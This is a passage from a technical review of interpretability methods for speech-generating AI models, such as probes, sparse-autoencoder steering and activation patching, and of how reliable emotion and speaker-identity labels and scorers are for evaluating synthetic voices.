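where the sum covers all 2,048 possible values of a₁. For the third token, it covers 2,048², or about 4.2 million pairs. Researchers could estimate these sums by sampling, but they can't read them off with a single multiplication by W. They could also apply the lens inside the small network, though by then it has already drawn the earlier tokens. This is a serious limitation for anyone interested in the speaker. Ballier and colleagues found that gender was most distinct in Mimi's second codebook, and Chang and colleagues read only the first.

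In some systems, a flow-matching decoder or a vocoder produces the voice after the last token. Neither chooses from a vocabulary, so there is no unembedding matrix W to multiply by. The logit lens therefore can't be used on the stage that supplies most of the voice in a system like MOSS-Speech.

These obstacles come from the logit lens rather than from speech output in general, so a method that needs no vocabulary could avoid them. The obstacles help explain why this popular tool from text research has revealed so little about generated voices.

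### Probes, retrieval and audible readouts

A trained probe is the most direct substitute for the logit lens, since it can read information that the output matrix doesn't pick up. Sternberg and colleagues trained linear probes that found more words than the lens in every model they compared. They trained each probe on 5 million speech-token positions, and the labels were easy to produce because software can align a transcript with a recording. There is no similar automatic way to label warmth. A probe is also limited to the categories it was trained on, so a probe for happy and sad voices would classify a sarcastic reply as one or the other.

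Retrieval requires no output matrix and no labels for the voice. Sternberg and colleagues used a version called the latent lens. They averaged a model's hidden states for each of many written words, then found the words whose averages were closest to a hidden state from speech. For the model built on Qwen2.5, the correct word was among the ten nearest 59 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the logit lens. The latent lens was less reliable on natural speech. For the published Llama model, its success rate fell from 68 per cent on synthetic prompts to 40 per cent on natural speech, while the logit lens's rate rose from 62 to 72 per cent.

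To study a voice, researchers could compare hidden states with recordings instead of written words. They would store the hidden states that a speech generator computes for thousands of clips, then listen to the clips whose states are nearest to one from the reply they want to explain. If those clips all sounded weary, researchers could reasonably guess that the state represents weariness. But the clips might also be similar because they share the same words or speaker, so the collection would need many speakers saying the same sentences in different ways. The method also couldn't identify a tone that was missing from the collection.

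Another possibility is to play a reply back to the model and ask it to name the speaker's emotion, as in *AudioLens*. This would show how the model processes the reply as input, but what led it to produce that voice could be quite different.

Researchers could also try to make the intermediate states audible. *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms* (Beguš and Zhou, 2021) examines WaveGAN, an early network that generates a waveform directly from 100 random numbers, without text or tokens. Each layer contains many parallel series of values spanning the same second of sound. Beguš and Zhou average these series into a single curve, from which they can measure pitch, loudness, duration and formants (the resonances that distinguish vowels). They also push one of the 100 input numbers far beyond its normal range and follow the effect through the layers.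 If that number is linked to the sound "s", for example, a researcher can see where in the network the hiss begins to form.

WaveGAN's four intermediate layers differ in the range of frequencies they can represent. For 1.024 seconds of audio, they have 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 points, or 62.5, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 points a second. A curve can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so a voice pitched at 200 Hz can appear as a vibration only in the last two layers. A researcher could play the last curve as muffled sound, but the earlier ones would be useful mainly for showing when something happens.

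This works because every layer of WaveGAN follows the time course of the final waveform. The hidden states of a language model that predicts codec tokens do not, so averaging them would not produce a sound. The method is more promising for the convolutional network that turns Qwen3-Omni's codes into a waveform. Even there, it would show how the system renders a warm voice from the codes the Talker has selected, but the reason for selecting them would lie earlier in the system.

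Researchers could take a hidden state from a middle layer of the language model, pass it directly to the part of the system that draws audio tokens, decode those tokens and listen. Repeating this layer by layer might show where a reply starts to sound warm. David Africa's swaps between speakers in Qwen3-TTS have already shown that decoding altered tokens can be informative. But the results could mislead if the later parts of the system have learned to work only with states from the last layer, because a codec will turn almost any tokens into sound. When Glazer and colleagues skipped layers on the input side, Qwen2-Audio kept repeating one memorised sentence. A speech generator might likewise produce a pleasant default voice unrelated to the reply. Researchers could check for this by changing the prompt while keeping the words of the reply and the random seed the same. If the audio from the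 middle layers sounded equally warm whatever the prompt, the warmth would probably come from skipping the later layers.

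## Experiments that change features inside speech generators

The logit lens is hard to apply to codec tokens because the tokens have no names. Sparse autoencoders and steering avoid this problem because they don't depend on a vocabulary. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* used them to alter recordings of human speech. Other teams have used them inside the networks that generate speech, and those experiments are the strongest evidence that standard interpretability tools can work on speech output.

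### Encoding, changing and decoding a hidden state

A sparse autoencoder encodes a hidden state x as a list z of feature activations, then decodes z into x̂, an approximation of x. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, the two steps are

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest activations. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Column d_j of W_dec is the direction in which feature j moves the state.

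To steer, researchers add an amount α to the activations of a chosen set of features F and decode the result:

x_new = x̂ + α Σ d_j, summed over the features j in F.

Suppose x̂ is (3, 1), the laughter feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and α is 10. The new state is (3 + 6, 1 + 8) = (9, 9), and the model continues from there. Because the formula starts from x̂, not x, the autoencoder's error enters the model even when α is zero. A fair baseline therefore also passes the state through the autoencoder.

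### Laughter, gender and speed in CosyVoice3

CosyVoice3 contains a language model that reads text and generates 25 speech tokens a second. A flow-matching decoder and a vocoder then turn these tokens into sound. Koriagin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders at several layers of the language model, using about 250 million tokens. Each autoencoder rewrote a state of 896 numbers as 16,384 features, with 50 active per token.

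The team classified each feature by the 20 positions where it activated most strongly. If at least 16 of these were speech tokens, the feature counted as audio; if at most four were, it counted as text; otherwise, it counted as mixed. At layer 12, 47 per cent of features were mixed. At layer 20, 74 per cent were audio features and only 4 per cent were mixed. In the last layer, 83 per cent were text features, which is odd because the model chooses speech tokens from that layer. The sequences analysed there were much shorter and consisted mostly of text positions, so the result may reflect the data more than the model.

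Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model that accepts text and audio, then named the features from the examples that activated them most, which were one-second clips for audio features. To test each name, Gemini rated how well the name fitted other examples, some from the same feature and some from different ones. The team summarised the ratings as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching example gets a higher rating than a non-matching one, so guessing gives 0.5. At layer 20, the AUROC was 0.921 for text features, 0.653 for audio features and 0.558 for mixed features.

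The low audio score could mean that the features have no single meaning, but Gemini may also be poor at describing sound. An earlier version of Gemini gave prosody judgements that correlated only weakly with listeners' judgements. A one-second clip also spans 25 speech tokens, and Gemini has to identify which sound activated the feature. The scores could also be too high, because the same model wrote and judged the names and might repeat its mistakes.

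Steering provides a separate check because other tools measured the results. The team changed three features at layer 20, one at a time, while the system read ten texts aloud in each of 40 voices.

| Feature | Measurement | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter | Probability of laughter | 0.015 | 0.791 |
| Speaker gender | Probability that the voice is male | 0.629 | 0.944 in one direction, 0.063 in the other |
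| Speaking rate | Duration of voiced speech | 3.96 seconds | 10.57 seconds when slowed, 2.75 when sped up |

These effects are large, and Koriagin and colleagues report that the spoken content stayed the same. The gender feature worked on both male and female voices. CosyVoice3 copies its voice from a sample recording, and the intervention also changed the hidden states for that sample. Part of the gender effect may therefore come from changing how the model processes the sample, which is speech input.

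It is hard to judge how unnatural the interventions were, because the paper doesn't precisely define the scale it uses for a feature's usual activation. The laughter result multiplied this scale by α = 60. The resulting value is far outside the normal range if the scale is the feature's average when active, but could be ordinary if the scale is the average over all tokens. For example, a feature that reaches 2 on one token in 100 and is otherwise zero has an average of 0.02 over all tokens, and 60 times that is only 1.2.

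The study covers one small model, with about half a billion parameters, and larger systems may organise voices differently. The paper also gives the model 28 layers in the main text but 24 in an appendix. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* lists 24 for the Qwen2.5 model of the same size in CosyVoice2, so 24 is probably right, which would put layer 20 close to the output.

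### Finding emotion features in IndexTTS2

IndexTTS2 takes one recording for the speaker's voice and another for the style, so researchers can generate angry and neutral versions of the same sentence in the same voice. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* used the model to generate every combination of 400 texts, seven emotions and 20 voices, or 56,000 utterances. Because every emotion appears with the same texts and voices, a feature that responds to a particular word or speaker should activate equally often for every emotion.

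This crossed design also reduces the shortage of labels, because the researchers know which emotion they requested for each utterance, though a listener might not hear that emotion.

The team trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features, 32 of them active per token, on layer 16 of the network that generates speech tokens. To choose features, they generated another 43,408 utterances, divided equally among happy, angry, sad and neutral speech. Each feature's score for an emotion was the share of utterances with that emotion in which it fired at least once, minus the share of matching neutral utterances in which it did. A feature that fired in 90 per cent of angry utterances and 20 per cent of neutral ones would score 0.7 for anger.

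They selected the six highest-scoring features for each emotion. All six anger features scored 1, so they fired in every angry utterance and in none of the neutral ones. No feature was in the top six for more than one emotion.

A perfect score doesn't prove that the features represent anger. The experiment keeps the text and voice constant, but the style recording changes with the emotion. If the angry recordings also differed in some other way, such as background noise, a feature could respond to that instead.

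Steering a single feature gives a better idea of what it does. Raising one emotion-related feature increased average pitch from 168 to 191 Hz, or just over two semitones. It also increased the energy of the speech by 16 per cent, with no detectable change in duration. This feature may represent a higher, louder voice, which could contribute to several emotions. Happiness responded steadily to steering one feature, while anger and sadness responded better to steering several together.

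The features also depend on the size of the autoencoder, so a count such as "anger has six features" partly reflects the researchers' choices. A version with 10,240 features reconstructed the states more accurately but divided emotion among more features, so the team kept the smaller version.

### Random features and the emotion scorer

To test control over emotion, the team started with neutral speech and raised all six selected features together. They compared this with raising six random features and with global steering, which adds the average difference between emotional and neutral hidden states. To score the generated speech, they used emotion2vec, a model that represents a recording's emotion as a vector, and measured how similar the speech's vector was to the average vector for real recordings of the target emotion. Twenty listeners also rated how accurately the speech expressed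 the emotion, from 0 to 5, and the team pooled these ratings across emotions.

| Intervention | Anger (scorer) | Happiness (scorer) | Sadness (scorer) | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six random features | 0.892 | 0.813 | 0.858 | 1.82 |
| Global steering | 0.910 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 3.10 |
| Six selected features | 0.912 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 3.22 |

For anger, the scorer's results for random and selected features differed by only 0.02. Listeners' ratings of the two methods differed by 1.4 points on a five-point range. The comparison is inexact because the paper gives no listener rating for anger alone, but the scorer clearly rated the random features much too high, given how they sounded to listeners.

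Other anger scores add to the doubt. Random features in IndexTTS2 outscored four other speech generators, including CosyVoice and EmoVoice, which scored between 0.806 and 0.857 when asked for an angry voice. They also outscored features that the team selected by two other rules, one based on activation size and the other on individual tokens, which scored 0.822 and 0.825. The scorer may be responding to something besides anger, such as general disturbance in the voice or the overall sound of IndexTTS2. The results table has no score for unsteered neutral speech, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.892 was there before steering.

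The scorer ranked the three methods in the same order as the listeners for every emotion, so it may be useful for choosing between two versions of a system. But a score of 0.892 is not evidence that a voice sounds angry. An auditor who uses such a scorer should also score unsteered speech and random interventions, and have people listen to a sample.

Listeners also gave similar ratings to speech steered with the selected features and speech steered globally. With 20 raters, the gap of 0.12 could easily be chance. The advantage of sparse features is that researchers can change and examine them one at a time. A small check on Llasa also moved speech towards anger, but this was again measured with emotion2vec.

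### Steering with average differences

Global steering doesn't require an autoencoder. *EmoSteer-TTS* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of it to F5-TTS, E2-TTS and CosyVoice2. It used 6,900 recordings of neutral speech and six emotions to calculate the average differences between emotional and neutral activations in the systems' flow-matching networks. This extends interpretability to a stage where the logit lens can't be used.

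The team used emotion2vec to find the 200 positions in the hidden-state sequence where the difference most increased the target emotion. They also used it to score the finished speech, so a high score might partly reflect emotion2vec's quirks. They therefore added SenseVoice as a second scorer. In F5-TTS, steering raised the similarity to the target emotion from 0.07 to 0.29 as measured by emotion2vec, and from 0.04 to 0.26 as measured by SenseVoice. The equal gains make it unlikely that the method only exploits emotion2vec, though two scorers can share a bias.

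Listeners rated how well the strength of the emotion matched the intended strength on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.00 for F5-TTS, 3.56 for CosyVoice2 and 3.38 for E2-TTS. Steering harder than in the main tests could make the speech unintelligible. In F5-TTS, which turns noise into speech in 32 steps, steering had little effect during the first third of the steps and more effect later.

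The average difference between two sets of recordings is easiest to interpret when the sets differ in only one respect. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* used software to stretch or compress 500 recordings without changing their pitch, so that the sets differed only in speaking rate. No comparable software changes only the emotion of a recording.

The same study found that probes can read information from a layer where changing it has no effect. In three TTS systems, probes distinguished slow from fast speech almost perfectly at nearly every layer, but steering changed the speed only around the middle of the network, so high probe accuracy did not show where to intervene.

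How researchers apply the direction matters too. Adding a fixed amount at every token can compound, because each changed token affects the next. With v as the unit direction for speed, s(x) as the state's current position along it, and t as the target, the team instead set

x_new = x + (t − s(x))v.

The correction becomes zero once the state reaches the target. In a test of very slow speech with Qwen3-TTS, 92 per cent of generations never finished with a fixed correction, but every generation finished with this one.

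### Tracing a question's rising pitch

Swapping hidden states between two ordinary outputs can show how information travels through a generator without pushing the model into an unusual state. *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (Vigneaux and Cole, 2026) did this in CSM and Fish Audio S2. Both systems, like Moshi, have a large network and a small one, but in these two the large network chooses the token for codebook 0 and the small one chooses the rest.

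Vigneaux and Cole had each system read three sentences in ten voices, with a full stop and with a question mark, three times each. This produced 90 matching pairs of statements and questions per system. For the final word of each statement, they reran the small network with the large network's hidden states from the matching question. In CSM, this raised the share of statements with rising pitch from 17 to 90 per cent, while replacing only the codebook-0 tokens gave 20 per cent. The reverse swap removed the rise from most questions. Fish Audio S2 behaved similarly, although its codebook 0 had a small effect.

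In these systems, information about the rise therefore passes from the large network's hidden state to the later codebooks and almost bypasses codebook 0. An auditor who read only the predictions for codebook 0 would miss it. The experiment comes closer to an explanation than most steering studies because it traces a difference that the model itself produced. But the researchers already knew the origin of that difference, because they had changed the punctuation.

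They also tried to steer intonation with average differences taken from human speech. This moved 56 to 72 per cent of recordings across the boundary between rising and non-rising pitch. But statements steered towards a rise matched the typical human question in only 11 per cent of cases in CSM and 1 per cent in Fish Audio S2. Most ended on a high, level pitch instead. Steering with a direction taken from a probe barely changed the pitch, even though the probe could distinguish statements from questions. They relied on acoustic measurements and did not run a listening test.

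### Control and explanation

A feature that can make a model laugh may have played no part in a particular laugh. Suppose a voice assistant laughs 40 times without being asked, and a laughter feature is active before ten of those laughs. Raising the feature's activation might produce laughter every time, but the feature could account for at most a quarter of those 40 laughs.

To explain those laughs, researchers would collect them, check whether the feature was active just before each one, and regenerate the reply with the feature set to zero. If the laugh usually disappeared and random variation between samples didn't explain it, the feature would be part of the cause. Researchers would still have to find what activated the feature, such as a joke from the caller or a word in the reply.

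A single feature may not account for laughter in CosyVoice3. Koriagin and colleagues found that a probe on the whole hidden state at layer 20, where they steered, separated laughter from neutral speech perfectly. The best single feature at that layer reached an AUROC of only 0.695, compared with 0.929 for the best one at layer 16. These probes used the end of the sample recording, so they concern laughter the model receives and may not apply to laughter it produces. But at least two features at layer 20 had labels describing laughter, so the model may have several ways to produce it.

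Suppressing a feature is a better test of whether the model relies on it. In IndexTTS2, the researchers started with emotional speech and lowered the selected features. For anger, similarity to neutral speech was 0.939 after lowering the selected features and 0.841 after lowering random ones, which suggests that the selected features contribute to the anger a user requests. For sadness, the two scores were nearly the same, at 0.941 and 0.939. These scores also come from emotion2vec, so its weaknesses apply here too.

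Another approach starts from the finished sound and looks for its causes in the prompt. Kang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *AudioGenX*, applied it to AudioGen, which generates sound effects from written descriptions. For each word, their method learns a weight m between 0 and 1. It tries to make two things true. Keeping the words in proportion to m should leave the model's internal state almost unchanged, while keeping them in proportion to 1 − m should change it a lot. If e is the original state, the main part of the objective is

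L = −cos(e, e_keep) + cos(e, e_remove),

where cos measures the similarity of two states and training makes L as small as possible. Further terms keep the weights small.

The team tested the explanations on 1,000 descriptions by generating new sounds and measuring how much an audio classifier's confidence in its original top label changed. Keeping the important words changed it by 0.132, nearly the same as the 0.128 from resampling with the full description. Removing them changed it by 0.405, compared with 0.195 for random weights. Measuring the variation from sampling alone is a useful precaution that steering studies could adopt.

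AudioGenX can also explain individual outputs. AudioGen made two clips from the same description, one with birdsong and one without, and AudioGenX gave the word "birds" a weight of 0.54 for the first and 0.14 for the second. The weights don't explain why only one clip contained birdsong, since the prompt was the same and the difference may be due to chance. For a voice, the method could show whether the word "gentle" in an instruction influenced the delivery. If the voice sounded gentle when nobody had asked for that, the prompt might contain no word that explains it.

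### Conversations and particular people

All of these generators were open models working from supplied text. Outsiders can't run the same experiments on proprietary speech-to-speech agents without access to their hidden states. The emotion study also used deliberately neutral sentences, such as "The package was delivered this morning." In a conversation, the model's tone may depend on the caller's voice, earlier turns and the words of its own reply. Chang and colleagues steered PersonaPlex during simulated conversations, but not to change how it sounded.

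There is even less evidence for the identities of particular speakers. A feature that makes a voice sound male may not make it resemble a specific man. Accent can also be confused with identity. In the recordings Koriagin and colleagues used for their accent probes, one person supplied all the Welsh speech and another all the New Zealand speech, so those probes may partly detect the individual speakers.

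Steering can apparently affect specific speakers. *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (2026) describes TruS, a system that uses steering to make a speech generator "unlearn" speakers. With a method like this, researchers choose the speaker in advance, but an auditor checking for impersonation would also need to find voices nobody thought to look for, such as the voice of a broadcaster whose recordings were common in the training data.

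## Annotation and listening studies of generated speech

To show that steering made a voice sadder, researchers need to know how sad it sounded before and after. Speech recognition is easier to evaluate because a written transcript settles most disputes about whether the output is right. Even so, *CORAA* (2021), a corpus of Brazilian Portuguese, reports more disagreement than expected among people checking recordings for speech recognition, partly because its source collections followed different transcription rules. A shared rule can remove much of that disagreement, but no rule settles whether a voice assistant's "of course" was warm or condescending, and there is usually no record of what listeners heard in it or which word the speaker meant to stress.

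### How far listeners agree about emotion

Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the share of rater pairs who give a clip the same label and Pₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often raters use each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. If pairs of raters agreed 50 per cent of the time and chance alone would produce 35 per cent, κ would be 0.15 / 0.65 = 0.23.

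*Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) gives that value for MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast speech, and 0.48 for IEMOCAP, a set of dialogues performed by actors. *Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025) lists 0.27 for IEMOCAP. The two IEMOCAP figures may differ because they cover different clips or categories, since kappa rises when researchers merge similar emotions or leave out clips without a majority label. *Style Amnesia* also lists 0.43 for MELD, a set of television dialogue, and 0.42 for CREMA-D. Raters reached no agreed label for 19.4 per cent of MSP-Podcast clips and 25 per cent of IEMOCAP clips.

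Collecting more data has not removed the disagreement. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) describes MSP-Podcast 2.0, which has 267,905 utterances from 3,641 speakers, each utterance labelled by at least five raters. The paper measures disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when all labels match and 1 when they are spread evenly over the nine emotion categories. Between 20 and 34 per cent of clips score above 0.6, depending on the part of the corpus. If five raters gave one label each, a score above 0.6 would mean that no more than two agreed. But the measure also counts secondary labels, which raters choose from a list of 17 that includes "amused" and "disappointed", according to *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025).

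Agreement between annotators depends heavily on the categories they are given. Three annotators reached a kappa of 0.86 in *Human-Guided Reasoning with Large Language Models for Vietnamese Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), but they chose only between angry, calm and panic. Numerical ratings don't solve the problem of low agreement either. MSP-Podcast raters also score how active, positive and dominant a speaker sounds, and the 2022 paper reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 to 0.33 on these scales. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) cites 0.667 as the usual minimum for a reliable corpus.

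Published accuracy figures can hide disagreement among listeners. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) reports that the organisers of a 2025 emotion-recognition challenge excluded clips without an agreed label from the test set. An auditor can't exclude a voice assistant's ambiguous replies, and should report the split if half the listeners hear concern and half hear pressure.

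### Captions that describe a voice

Developers who want a system to follow an instruction such as "speak in a hushed, nervous voice" need recordings with matching descriptions. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) lists 45,000 hours of captioned speech for ParlerTTS and 2,700 for ParaSpeechCaps.

*Scaling Rich Style-Prompted Text-to-Speech Datasets* (2025) describes ParaSpeechCaps, a dataset of speech captions built from 59 style tags. The captions involved much less human listening than the dataset's hours of audio suggest. To describe a speaker's usual voice, annotators heard three to eight clips totalling 20 to 40 seconds, saw the speaker's name if it was available, and chose at least three tags. The team labelled a larger set automatically. A text model then turned the tags into sentences.

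*Towards Fine-Grained and Multi-Granular Contrastive Language-Speech Pre-training* (2026) describes this procedure as typical. The text model can make a caption more fluent, but it can't add anything reliable about the recording beyond the tags. Tags for a speaker's usual voice also can't show how one sentence differed from the next. Annotators who recognised a famous name may have described the person's reputation. In the 2026 paper, a model instead captions each recording directly, and specialist tools check the result. This should capture more detail, but the captions' accuracy is limited by that of the models that write and check them.

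### Instructions as labels

A speech generator can produce its own labelled data, because the experimenter sets the text, the voice and the style. This works well for words. In *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?*, Labrak, Sanchez-Cortes and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-TTS read the transcripts of 54 hours of real banking calls. They labelled the synthetic speech with the same transcripts, added recorded room acoustics, and trained a recogniser on the real and synthetic speech together. Its word error rate on real calls was 8.01 per cent, compared with 8.68 per cent after training on real speech alone. When the synthetic speech had no added room acoustics, the rate was 8.74 per cent, so the sound of the synthetic speech mattered, but the instructed text was accurate enough to serve as a label.

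The emotion a system is told to express is a less reliable label. In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025), 40 people tried to identify the emotion in human and synthetic speech. They chose the intended emotion 70.8 per cent of the time for human recordings, 62.0 per cent for F5-TTS, 58.1 per cent for CosyVoice2 and 39.4 per cent for StyleTTS2. The task was harder because the words of some sentences suggested a different emotion from the voice. F5-TTS scored within nine points of the human recordings, so much of its apparent failure reflects how hard emotions are to identify by ear. StyleTTS2 scored more than 30 points below the human recordings.

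The instruction becomes a less accurate label as a conversation continues. Lin and colleagues asked five speech-to-speech models to keep one speaking style throughout a conversation. When GPT-4o mini was told to sound sad, the share of replies that a scorer classified as sad fell by an average of 65.3 percentage points from the first reply to the next three, although the model could still restate the instruction correctly every time. An experimenter who labelled all four replies "sad" would therefore mislabel many of them. Even a single reply can be unpredictable. Sigurgeirsson found that speech from systems controlled by written prompts typically varies in uncontrollable ways for the same text and instruction.

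The crossed design in the IndexTTS2 experiments has the same limitation, so researchers still need listeners or a scorer to find out whether the speech sounds angry.

### Emotion scorers on synthetic speech

Emotion recognition models can fail on synthetic speech even when people hear the intended emotion. In *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had four annotators discard synthetic clips whose target emotion was unclear, then tested a version of emotion2vec trained on human recordings. The model correctly classified 99.64 per cent of human clips from TESS, a collection of the same sentences read with different emotions, but only 15.31 per cent of synthetic clips made from the same texts. It recognised half of the angry synthetic clips and none of the happy, sad, neutral or disgusted ones.

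The contrast is probably too strong. The classifier had trained on other TESS recordings, which makes its score on human speech look unusually good. The annotators were graduate students from the research group who judged whether a known target emotion was clear, which is easier than naming the emotion without a hint. But accuracy also fell on IEMOCAP, from 71 to 50 per cent, and the failure on TESS is so large that lenient annotators probably don't explain all of it.

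To locate the cause, Ge and colleagues passed human recordings through parts of CosyVoice 2. When they converted the recordings into tokens and back into sound, accuracy was 84 per cent, the same as for the originals. When the language model generated the tokens from text, accuracy fell to about 35 per cent, even with the original recording as the voice sample. Removing emotionally unclear clips raised it to only about 50 per cent. The mismatch therefore arises mainly when the language model chooses speech tokens, the stage that most steering experiments change.

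Training a classifier on synthetic speech helps only with familiar generators. One classifier trained on both human and synthetic speech averaged 89 per cent on synthetic test clips similar to its training data, but 49 per cent on clips from generators absent from that data. An auditor testing a new voice model would usually be dealing with a generator the classifier was not trained on.

Lin and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result. Three annotators per clip judged whether 720 generated clips matched the requested emotion (480 clips) or accent (240 clips). Agreement between the scorer and the majority verdict, measured with a two-rater kappa, was 0.476 for emotion2vec and 0.809 for an accent classifier. Restricting emotion2vec to four emotions probably helped, since Ge and colleagues used a larger set. An agreement of 0.476 is also about as high as human raters reach in common emotion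 corpora, so emotion2vec can't do much better against labels of that quality.

### Recognising a speaker

Speaker identity has much better labels, because a recording's metadata usually names the person who spoke. But listeners may not hear the voice as that person's. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners, who heard pairs of recordings and decided whether the speaker was the same. The recordings covered the voices of 100 public figures and included real speech, clones and blends of two voices.

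Listeners answered "different" 41 per cent of the time when a pair consisted of a real recording and a clone of the same person. They answered "different" 31 per cent of the time for two real recordings of the same person made on different occasions, so cloning added about ten percentage points to the error rate.

Tang and Groh compared these judgments with 11 speech models. Each model turns a recording into a vector, and they scored each pair of recordings by the similarity of its vectors. The best model's scores correlated at 0.656 with the proportion of listeners who answered "same", which means they explained 43 per cent of the variance. Because listeners disagree, even a perfect model could explain only about 70.5 per cent, so the best model reached 61 per cent of the maximum. It agreed with the majority more often than 72 per cent of individual listeners did, which makes it a reasonable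 substitute for one listener but not for a panel.

A model's accuracy at recognising speakers is a poor guide to its agreement with human listeners. The model that best matched listeners in *VIPBench* had an error rate of 12 per cent against metadata labels, while four others had rates below 2 per cent. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.07 between a model's verification error and its match with human similarity ratings. In *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025), the choice of scoring model affected which synthetic voices appeared furthest from their targets.

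Similarity scores calibrated on human speech can also mislead when applied to voice clones. Tang and Groh used real recordings to fit a line predicting listeners' answers from similarity scores. For high-scoring synthetic pairs, listeners answered "same" less often than the line predicted. All the clones in the main test came from one commercial system, so the size of this error may differ for other systems.

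Scoring models can miss differences in accent. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. They used five scoring models to measure how far each clone was from its source, subtracted the normal variation between that speaker's own recordings, and found no difference between the two groups. But 67 listeners rated the accented clones as less similar to their sources than the standard clones were to theirs, a difference that was reliable for only two of the three cloning systems. The listeners also found the clones easier to understand than the originals, especially for accented speakers, so the systems may have weakened the accents.

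### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly ask audio language models to judge speaking style. In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave four speech-to-speech models 20 detailed instructions, such as stressing a word or sobbing. Four people and two language models rated the 80 resulting clips from 1 to 5. The average correlation was 0.596 between two people, 0.640 between a person and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.355 between a person and GPT-4o-audio.

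Gemini's result doesn't show that it judges style better than people do. The team combined five of Gemini's answers for each clip, which reduces random variation, while each person rated a clip only once. The lowest score was also for speech with the wrong words, so some of the agreement may reflect the words rather than the voice. For the style of one-minute role-play dialogues, the correlation between two people fell to 0.253, so there was little human agreement to compare a model's ratings against.

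Ge and colleagues found strong evidence that audio language models rely on words. Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o Audio identified emotions 73.3 per cent of the time on two collections where the text usually reveals the emotion. They averaged 19.6 per cent on TESS and CREMA-D, where people read the same sentences in different ways. These models may detect emotions that they don't report, as Peng and Nuchged found in other listening models, but an auditor sees only the models' answers.

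Language-model judges can still be useful for comparing whole systems. In *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models*, language models and 13 listeners compared captions from 14 systems. Their overall rankings correlated at 0.895, although many individual comparisons were nearly tied. Errors on individual items can average out in a ranking, but an auditor looking for one manipulative reply needs the judgment of that reply to be correct.

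### How scorer error shrinks an effect

Suppose an auditor suspects that an assistant sounds sad more often when the caller is sad. According to listeners, it sounds sad in 40 per cent of replies to sad callers and 20 per cent of replies to others. The auditor uses a scorer that flags a share h of the replies that sound sad and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. If p is the true share of sad-sounding replies, the scorer reports hp + f(1 − p), so

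measured difference = (h − f) × true difference.

Lin and colleagues also measured how well emotion2vec agreed with listeners, which gives a realistic value for h − f. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.511. If half the clips matched the requested style and both kinds of error were equally common, this coefficient would equal h − f, giving h ≈ 0.755 and f ≈ 0.245.

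| | Sad callers | Other callers | Difference | Replies needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad according to listeners | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 84 |
| Sad according to the scorer | 44.9% | 34.7% | 10.2 points | about 370 |

The last column again uses n ≈ 16σ²/δ², but with σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the average share. The scorer halves the effect and more than quadruples the number of replies needed to detect it.

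If the auditor knows h and f, dividing the measured difference by h − f recovers the true difference, provided the scorer makes errors at the same rate in both groups. If an intervention leaves the true share at 20 per cent but distorts the voice, raising f from 0.245 to 0.345, the measured share would rise from 34.7 to 42.7 per cent even though listeners would hear no increase. This may have happened with the random features in IndexTTS2. For the happy TESS clips that Ge and colleagues tested, h was zero, so no correction could recover the effect.

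### Identity, emotion and intention

Missing labels are probably not the main reason for the gap. If they were, researchers should be best at explaining the voice attributes with the best labels, such as speaker identity. VoxBlink2, one of the collections that Tang and Groh compare with their own, has labels for 111,284 speakers. Plentiful identity labels have produced good speaker-recognition systems, but experiments inside speech generators have revealed little about how a model comes to sound like a particular person.

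Speaking rate supports the explanation better. Software can measure it, and researchers have already found where in a speech generator steering changes it. Emotion falls between the two. Although raters disagree, existing labels are good enough to train probes and find features that change a voice. They are much less adequate for measuring the size of the change, because label errors add to the scorer's errors.

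Poor descriptions may also make features look less meaningful than they are, as may have happened with Gemini's names for audio features in CosyVoice3. Researchers could test this by having people name the same features by ear and checking whether other listeners can match those names to new clips.

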